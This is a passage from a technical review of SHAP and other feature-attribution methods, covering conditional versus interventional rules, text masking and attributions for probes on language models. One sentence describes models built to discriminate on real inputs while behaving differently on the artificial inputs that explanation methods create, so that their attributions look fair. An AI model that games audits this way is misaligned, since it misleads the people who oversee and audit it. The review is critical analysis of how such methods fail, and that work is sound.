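Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of the duplicate example to argue for the interventional rule. They distinguish a property of a person, such as height, from the number that someone enters into the algorithm. The entered numbers cause the output, regardless of how the properties affect one another. To measure the effect of one number, a researcher should therefore set it and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as the interventional rule does. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right and their definition was wrong, so later attempts to estimate the conditional averages more accurately made SHAP worse.

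The causal argument is convincing if the aim is to explain the function. Janzing and colleagues also tested both rules on linear models and found smaller errors for the interventional one. However, they took the correct attribution to be a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is the interventional value for a linear model, so their experiments add little to the argument.

Sundararajan and Najmi point out that conditional values cause a practical problem when every feature value of an input is unique in the training data, as often happens with continuous measurements. Conditioning on any one feature then leaves only that input, so the first feature added gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders in which features are added gives every feature the same attribution, regardless of the model. Averaging over nearby examples avoids this, but in the diabetes data the attributions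 changed with the definition of "nearby".

They prefer to replace absent features with values from one chosen baseline input. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could have the applicant's own age, so that age gets no credit, since the applicant can't change it. They prove that Shapley values with a baseline are the only attributions that satisfy a longer list of properties. But the proof takes the baseline as given, and they concede that sometimes no baseline is clearly better than another.

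In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right rule depends on whether the explanation should be "true to the model", which calls for interventional values, or "true to the data", which calls for conditional values. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. They then added body mass index, which was not an input, to the list of features to explain. The interventional rule gave it no credit, but the conditional rule gave it some because it correlates with the model's inputs.

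They then tried each rule on a task that should suit it. For loans, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was guaranteed because the model was a logistic regression, where moving a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly the feature's interventional value.

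The other task was to find genes that affect the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and give the rest zero weight. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they can be nonzero even for genes that have zero weight in the lasso. A researcher could instead keep the interventional values and fit an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes. A gene can also have a nonzero conditional value merely because it correlates with one that matters, so conditional values can suggest which genes to test next but aren't evidence of a cause.

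Chen and colleagues consider the interventional rule best for most explanations of models. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that being true to the model ignores the context in which people use it, which doesn't help in judging its effects on real populations. The objection has some force because a lender's model may ignore ethnicity but use a postcode that closely tracks it, and only conditional values would give ethnicity any credit. But Chen and colleagues note that measuring correlations directly can also detect such a proxy, without mixing the correlations into an explanation of the model. Both rules remain in use, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes values under both and describes them in the same terms.

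### Impossible inputs and redundant features

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between the rules a catch-22. (This is a different Kumar from the one cited earlier on concept removal.) Their example for the interventional rule is a model with three inputs, where x3 is always x1·x2. If x1 is 2 and x2 is 3, then x3 is 6. To compute v for x1 and x2 alone, the interventional rule replaces the 6 with values from other examples, such as −1. The training data contained no inputs like (2, 3, −1), so the model's output there may be arbitrary, but that output still affects the explanation.

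The artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates also make deception possible. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and co-workers, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the attributions look fair.

The conditional rule has the opposite problem, because attributions depend on which redundant features a researcher lists. Suppose f = A·B, where A and B are independent with an average of 0, and both are 1 in the input to explain. The attributions are ½ each. Then add a feature C that always equals B. The value v rises from 0 to 1 once A and at least one of B and C are known. A triggers the rise unless it is added first, so it gets ⅔, while B and C get ⅙ each. A's share grows by a third although the function is the same. If B were a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking substitute, two fairness audits of the same model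 could produce different attributions.

Kumar and colleagues also compare Shapley values with accounts of what people want from explanations. They conclude that the values don't naturally meet those needs, and advise against using them outside narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues reply that each rule is meaningful in its proper context. This is a good answer to the objection that there should be only one rule, but it doesn't remove the impossible inputs. In the duplicate example, attributions of 101 and −100 are true to the function but would still mislead anyone who wanted to know how it behaves on real data.

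### Predicting the effect of a change

People often read an attribution as a prediction about what would happen if the feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this reading can fail completely. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: this is local accuracy, with the average output over the background data as the starting value.
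- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Interventional SHAP values have both. (Conditional values lack linearity when features are correlated, since x2 gets ½ in the duplicate example although its own function is zero.)

If a model has one feature, and its output is 5 at x = 1 and averages 3 over the background data, completeness fixes the attribution at 2. But the output could be rising, falling or flat around x = 1, as long as its values elsewhere keep the average at 3. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature increases the output. With several features, an attribution can also be near zero because a feature's effects cancel out, as with the fare in the Titanic example. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that nevertheless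 interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning no effect.

The theorem concerns tests between two hypotheses, for example that a model's output is sensitive to a feature or that it isn't. Someone who ignores the model and answers "sensitive" 70% of the time is right for 70% of the sensitive models and 30% of the others, and these two rates sum to 100% however often they answer "sensitive". Under the theorem, no way of using the attributions can guarantee a larger sum if the models can be flexible enough, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

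This result concerns the worst case, and trained models may be better behaved than the ones in the proof. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found average-case failures for random polynomials and on eight standard datasets. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where attributions do identify the function's behaviour. For other models, they recommend asking a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. For example, to find out whether a feature matters near x, one changes the feature and records the output.

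The theorem concerns exact attributions, so more accurate estimation would not help. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a similar point with functions for which exact Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, or give a relevant feature a score of zero.

### Deleting and replacing words

The usual way to make a word absent from text is to delete it or replace it with a mask token. This follows neither rule exactly, but it is closer to Sundararajan and Najmi's baseline, with an empty slot as the baseline value. It also produces text that a model rarely sees. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, give the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond to the broken grammar as well as to the missing words.

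Substituting other words can go wrong too. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that lets the user choose the replacements. In its example, the model is told that Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL, and is a lawyer, and has to continue with his interests. Masking only "Palm" would leave a city that doesn't exist. Replacing "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" is better, but it puts Seattle in Florida unless "FL" changes too. Miglani and colleagues therefore suggest treating strongly correlated parts, such as city and state, as one feature.

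In the results, "Palm Coast" had an attribution of 1.08 for golfing and "lawyer" had 0.76. "Dave" had 0.47 for golfing and −0.45 for cooking. These scores are relative to the replacements, so the scores for "Dave" compare it with other names and can't show what the model would predict for a person without a name.

Mihaila and colleagues have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill the gaps with fluent text. Their method is a version of LIME, so its scores are not Shapley values, but it has the same problem of absent words. For each of 20 samples, Claude keeps the known words unchanged and rewrites the rest. They instruct it to preserve the classifier's label in half of the samples and to push the text towards a different label in the other half.

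They tested the method on 150 short texts and compared its scores with the words that human annotators had marked as the reason for the label. The classifiers were versions of BERT. The table gives the AUROC for ranking marked words above the others.

| Method | Sentiment | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with deletion | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
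| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| Free paraphrasing by a language model | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, so it needs access to the model's internals. Deletion does worst on grammar, as one would expect, since removing words from an ungrammatical sentence usually leaves another ungrammatical sentence.

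The gain over deletion is large, but the lead over Integrated Gradients is uncertain. There were only 50 texts per task, and when GPT-4.1 wrote the replacements, LIME-LLM fell to 0.578 on sentiment and 0.550 on toxic posts, below Integrated Gradients on both. A more basic problem is that agreement with annotators doesn't measure faithfulness to the classifier. If a classifier relied on a surface cue, a faithful attribution would highlight that cue even though no annotator would. LIME-LLM may also score well partly because Claude can predict which words people consider important. Claude's replacements have to change the label, and the prompt forbids synonyms for important words, so the replacements could reflect Claude's interpretation of the text more than the classifier's.

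Fluent replacement also brings text explanations closer to the conditional rule, with the same consequences as in the duplicate example. In a review that calls a film "dull and boring", a fluent substitute for "dull" is likely to be another negative word, such as "slow". The prediction then barely changes, so "dull" gets little credit even if the classifier depends heavily on it. Asking for replacements that fit a different label counteracts this, but those replacements no longer follow the natural distribution of words.

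### Units and computing time

Computing exact SHAP values for a text of 20 tokens requires evaluating v on 1,048,576 subsets. Grouping the tokens into five phrases reduces the number to 32, but the scores then describe phrases instead of individual tokens.

*Reversing Causal Assumptions* (Kaeberlein and Alikanhi, 2025) used SHAP on a classifier that predicts an American football team's chance of winning from its fans' comments during the game. The study left out very long comments because of the computing time, and one analysis grouped words into short phrases. The word "game" had a score of −0.006, while the phrase "bad game" had −0.022. Part of the difference may arise because "game" also occurs in cheerful comments, but the single-word score alone would suggest that the word "game" itself slightly lowers the predicted chance of winning.

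Theory also supports scoring features in groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when one group of features is correlated, scores for single features can't represent even some very simple functions, while scores for groups can, though the proof doesn't show which groups to use.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose which segments of text to treat as features, then runs Kernel SHAP on them. It removes segments, collects ten responses from the language model to each altered prompt, and records how often the answer meets a condition such as containing "no". The standard SHAP software caps the number of subsets at 2,048 plus twice the number of features. For 20 segments, the cap is 2,088 subsets. Testing even these, which are 0.2% of all possible subsets, takes 20,880 responses.

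In the main example, GPT-4o mini decides whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who dislikes raw meat. Attributions for whole sentences had a fidelity score of 0.77. After the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", the score rose to 0.96. The score measures how the answer changes as segments are removed or restored in order of their attributions. Both the score and the attributions rely on deletion, so the score can't show whether the model is reacting to broken text.

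Boyle and colleagues also asked ten people to make explanations with the tool, and four others with machine learning experience to compare these with automatic ones. The four judges preferred the user-made explanation in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. MExGen starts from large units and refines the most important ones. With only four judges and ten sets of explanations, the percentages are imprecise, though the gap between the user-made explanations and PartitionSHAP's is wide. The judges chose the explanation they found most helpful, and people who can redraw the segments after seeing the scores may stop when the result matches what they expected. Fixing the segments before computing any attributions would prevent that.

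## Applying SHAP to a probe

A probe turns a vector into a score, so the SHAP methods that work on other classifiers also work on a probe. But a researcher with a language model and a probe has more than one function to explain, and can easily mistake one function's attributions for evidence about another.

### Three functions

Let M be the part of the language model that turns a text into the representation h at the chosen layer. Let g be the probe's score for h, and let F be an output of the whole model, such as the log odds of "favourable" over "unfavourable" for a film review.

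| Function | Features | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The probe alone, g(h) | Coordinates of h, or sparse autoencoder units | Which parts of the representation moved the probe's score away from its average? |
| The model and the probe together, g(M(text)) | Tokens | Which words moved the probe's score? |
| The model's output, F(text) | Tokens | Which words moved the model's own answer? |

Suppose g is the tense probe and the review is "The film was dull". Explaining the probe alone gives a score for each numbered coordinate. Explaining the model and the probe together would probably credit "was", and explaining the model's output would probably credit "dull". All three explanations could be exact without contradicting each other.

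Only attributions for F concern the model's behaviour directly. Deleting the probe doesn't change the model's answers. The function g(M(text)) includes the model's early layers, so its attributions reflect some of the model's computation, but it then passes their output to a classifier that isn't part of the model. Miglani and colleagues describe a package for explaining F that applies Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling to the tokens of a prompt. The target can be a continuation that the user specifies or the one the model is most likely to generate.

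The functions also differ in how much computation they need. SHAP values for a linear probe alone can be calculated with a formula, while both functions of tokens require running the model on many altered texts. They also require deciding how to represent an absent word, which is a common problem when applying SHAP to text. Absent coordinates cause a similar problem if the probe is a neural network, because mixing coordinates from different texts creates vectors that no text produces.

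### A linear probe with two coordinates

Take a probe with weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0.2. The average representation in the background data is (0.5, 1), and the representation to explain is h = (1.5, 0). By Linear SHAP,

score = 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0 + 0.2 = 3.2

φ0 = 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0.2

φ1 = 2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 2

φ2 = −1 × (0 − 1) = 1

The attributions and the starting value add up to 3.2. The second coordinate gets a positive attribution although its value is 0, because it is below its average and has a negative weight. (φ0 equals b here only because the two averages cancel.)

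Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the same points new coordinates, (h1 + h2)/√2 and (h2 − h1)/√2. The weights rotate in the same way.

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | (1.5, 0) | (1.06, −1.06) |
| Average | (0.5, 1) | (1.06, 0.35) |
| Weights | (2, −1) | (0.71, −2.12) |
| Score | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Attributions | 2 and 1 | 0 and 3 |

The probe gives every text the same score as before, but the first coordinate's share of the total has fallen from two thirds to zero. Rotating by other angles gives this coordinate attributions from about −0.08 to 3.08, while the total, w·(h − average) = 3, stays the same. Changing a feature's units doesn't change its attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi use a model that takes temperature as a feature to explain that an attribution should not depend on the feature's scale, and w(x − average) doesn't.

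A transformer's axes are partly arbitrary. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites a result by Elhage et al. that rotating the vectors passed between a transformer's layers, and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate, gives a model that computes the same function. The original and rotated models would answer every prompt identically, and equivalent probes on them would make identical predictions, but SHAP could rank different coordinates as the most important.

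In practice the axes are not completely arbitrary, because some coordinates of trained transformers have special significance. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. But *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of the small model Pythia-70m, trained from different random starting points, and found that their axes differed by what looked like a random rotation. A claim such as "coordinate 412 encodes tense" may therefore hold for one copy but not for another.

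Sparse autoencoder units and the neurons inside a feed-forward block are better candidates for features. A nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so rotating them would change what the network computes.

### Features that only cancel noise

Even with meaningful axes, a feature can get a large attribution without carrying any information about the property. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a case like the earlier one in which steering failed. One coordinate contains the property z plus noise η, the other contains only η, and the probe's weights are w = (1, −1). If z is 1, η is 2 and both coordinates average zero, then h = (3, 2) and the score is 1. The first coordinate's attribution is 3, and the second's is −2 even though it contains only noise.

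The noise coordinate gets an attribution twice the size of the score, although it is independent of the property. A probe trained on that coordinate alone would do no better than guessing. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists SHAP among the methods that give attribution to suppressors, under both the conditional and interventional rules. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that the weights of a linear model have the same problem.

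The attribution of −2 correctly describes the probe, which needs the noise coordinate to cancel the noise in the other coordinate. It does not mean that the model stores the property in the noise coordinate.

### Correlated neurons

Researchers sometimes use a sparse probe to find the few neurons responsible for some behaviour. They add an L1 penalty, which penalises the total size of the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, and treat the neurons with nonzero weights as the location of the behaviour. This works badly if neurons are correlated. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, and in one text both are 1 above their average.

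| Weights | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) | SHAP attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 and 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 and 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 |

All three probes make the same predictions and have the same L1 penalty. When the neurons are nearly but not exactly equal, chance variation in the training data determines which one keeps a nonzero weight. Interventional SHAP then assigns all the credit to that neuron.

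*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether this happens in practice. It re-examined a claim by Gao and co-workers that a small set of neurons detects and influences hallucination, meaning false answers that a model presents as fact. The study used two related open models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, and three question sets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web queries). The models answered each question ten times. Cavus and colleagues labelled a question "faithful" if all ten answers were right and "hallucinated" if none was, and discarded the rest. They then used an L1 probe to select from 348,160 feed-forward neurons.

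The probes kept between two and nine neurons. On Gemma, they reached an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, so a few neurons can detect hallucination well on some datasets. The next table shows whether other neurons could also detect it. Its TriviaQA row comes from a repeat run that selected ten neurons.

| Questions | Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | Average overlap between selections from resampled data | Selected neurons that also rank at the top under an L2 penalty |
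|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close substitute. The overlap is the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in either, so 0.47 means that a typical pair of runs shared fewer than half of the neurons they selected between them. This is still far more than chance, since two random selections from 348,160 neurons would almost never overlap. The correlation counts are harder to interpret without a comparison to randomly chosen neurons, because almost any neuron might have one close match among so many.

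The neurons selected on NQ-Open and on BioASQ didn't overlap, yet the NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. This is the best evidence that the selection isn't unique, since two separate sets of neurons can evidently carry much of the same signal.

Cavus and colleagues also set the selected neurons to zero. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's on BioASQ fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. They report that zeroing random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce these effects, and conclude that the selected neurons play a causal role in hallucination but are not its only location. The causal claim deserves more caution, because switching off neurons that cause hallucination should raise accuracy. The drop may have occurred because the selection included neurons with both positive and negative weights, but doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy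 slightly in both models. Lower accuracy after both changes would fit general damage to the models, which Cavus and colleagues say they have not ruled out.

Anyone who applies SHAP to a sparse probe should refit the probe on resampled data and check whether the same features have the highest SHAP values. If they don't, attributing the probe's output to groups of correlated neurons, rather than to single neurons, would give more stable results.

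### SHAP scores compared with interventions

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) directly tested whether SHAP scores for a probe predict the effects of changing the language model's activations. The study, an October 2026 preprint, covers one model, GPT-2 Small (a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters), and one task, classifying sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative.

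A sparse autoencoder converted the representation of each sentence's last token at layer 7 into 32,768 units. A logistic probe with an L1 penalty used all the units and kept about 1,400 non-zero weights. A small neural network with 32 hidden units used only the 116 autoencoder units that had a non-zero weight in the logistic probe and were active in at least 5% of validation sentences.

The logistic probe was 76.1% accurate with an AUROC of 0.84, and the network was 73.5% accurate with an AUROC of 0.808. A classifier that used only a list of sentiment words scored 62.9%, so Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that the probe does more than detect those words. A text-only classifier with the full vocabulary would be a stricter baseline.

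For each probe, SHAP values were compared with two gradient-based alternatives: Integrated Gradients, with the background average as its baseline, and Gradient × Input, which uses the gradient at the input only. Both alternatives multiply the gradient by the feature's distance from its average. A linear probe has a constant gradient, so all three methods give w(x − average). For the network, where the methods can differ, the rank correlation was 0.80 between the two gradient methods, 0.62 between SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and 0.42 between SHAP and Gradient × Input. The size of the network's input weights was almost uncorrelated with the results of all three methods (at most 0.04).

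To measure a unit's effect on GPT-2 itself, they set it to zero or added to it, converted the units back into a representation, and let the model continue. The effect was the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word, relative to a run that passed through the autoencoder unedited, so that the autoencoder's reconstruction error didn't count. The table gives rank correlations between attributions, averaged over 2,000 sentences, and the effects of adding to each of the 116 units at the last token. "Size" ignores the signs of both, and "direction" includes them.

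| Probe and score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Logistic, weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Network, SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Network, Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Network, Gradient × Input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Network, size of input weights | −0.011 | (no sign) |

An asterisk marks results that remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. SHAP gives only a weak indication of which units matter to the model. Adding to the units' values at every token, instead of only the last, left no significant results for the network.

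The preprint reports four of eight significant results for the logistic probe in one place and two of four in another. Both counts describe the same data, but the larger one counts SHAP and the two gradient methods separately, although their scores are identical. For the network, two of seven tests were significant. A further experiment repeated the comparison ten times with 20 randomly chosen units, and none of the 80 tests for the logistic probe or the 70 for the network was significant after correction. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it sounds, because 20 units are too few to detect a modest correlation. The average correlation between SHAP and size on the logistic probe was 0.264 over those ten draws, almost the same as with all 116 units.

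The results on direction have a more serious problem. For the logistic probe, a unit's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 sentences and in the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same reviews, so the difference is due only to chance, and its sign is close to random. The network's attributions also cancel, because swapping an input with its background example reverses the sign of every attribution. We would therefore expect a correlation near zero even if GPT-2 used each unit exactly as the probe does. Averaging the absolute values of the attributions would avoid this problem when estimating the size of effects. The weights are the better guide to direction, since they don't cancel and predicted it fairly well.

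This also affects the comparison between averaged attributions and those for single sentences. Over 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated the units that ranked highest by either kind of score. Across all units, sentence-level SHAP predicted the size of the effects much better (a correlation of 0.414, compared with −0.269 for averaged scores, on the logistic probe), but mostly because it gives low scores to inactive units, and setting an inactive unit to zero does nothing. Among active units only, averaged scores did at least as well as sentence-level scores (0.285 compared with 0.202 for the logistic probe, and 0.371 compared with 0.077 for the network). Sentence-level scores still predicted the direction of the effects better (0.144 and 0.094, compared with −0.311 and −0.438). Xie and Al-Moubayed treat this advantage as one of their two robust findings. But the averaged scores are a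 single chance outcome reused for all 100 sentences, so the very small p-values they report overstate the evidence, and correlations of 0.144 and 0.094 are low.

For their other main finding, they edited sentences by either deleting the only sentiment word or adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions. They then tested whether attributions ranked the units whose activation had changed above randomly chosen units.

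| Score for the logistic probe | AUROC, inserted sentiment | AUROC, deleted sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the single sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| SHAP averaged over sentences | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Probe weights | 0.610 | 0.503 |

Attributions detected the inserted sentiment well, but the deleted sentiment hardly better than chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest this is because a deletion spreads small changes over many units. But the new clause always comes at the end of the sentence, next to the token whose units they examined, while a deleted word can be anywhere, so the difference in position could also explain the result. Inserting words at varying positions would show which explanation is right.

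The study is best read as a test of every step from probe to model. A weak correlation could mean that the probe relies on units that GPT-2 doesn't use for sentiment, or that a preference for "wonderful" over "awful" is a poor measure of how GPT-2 handles sentiment. It can't come from errors in the SHAP values, which are exact for a linear probe. As Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly stress, agreement among the attribution methods can't settle which explanation is right, because all of the methods explain the same probe. To find out which units drive GPT-2's preference, one could skip the probe and compute attributions for the preference itself, with the units as features.

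### Finding a surface cue with token attributions

Token attributions for the model and the probe together are most useful for discovering what a probe has learned. In the earlier full-stop example, the full stop raised or lowered the probe's score by about 2.2, and the coordinate that tracked truth moved it by 1.4. For the false statement "Paris is in Spain.", with the claim as one feature, the full stop as another, and balanced background data, the claim's attribution is −1.4 and the full stop's is 2.2. They sum to a score of 0.8, so the probe gives the statement a 69% probability of being true. If the probe detected truth, the full stop's attribution would be zero.

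As with the coughs in the emotion recordings, one example isn't enough. The next steps are to average the size of the full stop's attribution over many statements, then remove every full stop and measure accuracy again. A researcher who already suspected the full stop could go straight to removing it, but attributions may point to a cue nobody had thought of.

*Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models* (Marmello, 2025), a master's thesis, applied LIME and SHAP to two text classifiers, one for program code and one for web traffic. Both methods identified keywords that the classifiers relied on, and changing these keywords could alter the predictions. The classifiers were language models trained end to end, so the attributions explained the models' own output. Applied to a probe on a frozen model, the same procedure would explain the probe's score.

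Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, scored tokens for a probe directly. Their probes classify the relation between two names in a sentence, such as parent and child, from the outputs of attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) just before the model writes the second name. Each head's output is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. A linear probe's score therefore splits exactly into one share per token:

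share of token j = Σ ΔWm · (the part of input m that came from token j)

ΔWm is the weight of input m for the predicted relation minus a weighted average of its weights for the other relations. These shares are not Shapley values. They treat the attention pattern as fixed, and a token's contribution may include information that earlier layers moved to it from other words.

In a sentence about a bridge over a river, the probe correctly predicted the relation "crosses", and both "crosses" and "bridge" had high shares. "Bridge" doesn't express the relation, but it often appears alongside it. To find out how often probes rely on such words, Popovič and Färber compared the shares with TF-IDF scores, which measured how typical each word was of the predicted relation. The average rank correlation was only about 0.1 in all four models, and between 5.3% and 7.7% of the probes' errors closely matched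 the pattern expected from a word-based shortcut. They conclude that the probes don't rely mainly on vocabulary.

That conclusion is plausible but not established. Almost half of the positive shares fell on words typical of the predicted relation, but it is unclear how much would fall there by chance. Errors are also an odd place to look for reliance on cues, because a cue that holds throughout a dataset leads to correct predictions.

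Attributions to internal units can expose cues too. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced the scores of four probes on Gemma-2-2B back to the units of a transcoder, a network that imitates the feed-forward blocks with sparse units. The method follows contributions along linear paths and isn't SHAP. For the sentiment probe, the most informative unit was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect that the text is a review. For the probe that separated multi-step reasoning from simple recall, one unit was active on comparisons such as "formal or casual" and appeared in the explanations of 71 reasoning prompts and no recall prompts. This probe may therefore have partly learned to recognise a question format, which its accuracy alone would not have revealed.

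Some cues are harder to see in per-token SHAP values. Text length and grammatical form don't belong to any one token, so their effect may be spread across the sentence in small amounts. A single word can also carry both the cue and the property, as an insult does in a toxic message.

Token attributions are easy to confuse with the coloured text in many probing papers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, for example, colours each token by how far its representation lies along the probe's direction. That representation includes information from earlier tokens, so a high score on "the" does not mean that the word itself made the text look deceptive. The paper's two example texts differ only in the system prompt, so differences in colour on the same words come from the context. Finding out which words caused a high score requires changing words and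 recomputing the score.

### Why this cannot show use

Suppose a model that rates films from reviews detects the word "dull" and stores the result in two coordinates, u and v. Later layers use only u for the rating, while a sentiment probe reads only v. Token attributions for the probe's score and the model's rating would both highlight "dull", and they could match on every word across thousands of reviews. Yet erasing v would make the probe useless without changing any rating. Attributions can match because the same words affect both outputs, even if the model doesn't use what the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that attribution methods alone can't determine what information a model uses.

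Palit and colleagues found a similar separation in real models. For each prompt, they traced both the probe's score and the model's next token, then removed the units that appeared in only one of the two explanations. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Units removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
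| Only in the probe's explanation | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's explanation | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both explanations | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the units behind much of the probe's score had no effect on the next token. Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing output rely on separate mechanisms. The last row limits that claim, because the shared units affected the probe's score at least as much as the probe's own units did and also changed the next token. For truthfulness, the separation is much weaker, and in Llama-3.2-1B removing the probe's own units barely changed the truthfulness score. The comparison also lacks a condition that removes random units.

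The next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour. Detecting an insult might leave a model's next word unchanged but alter its tone two sentences later, so the toxicity units may affect longer outputs in ways this experiment could not detect.
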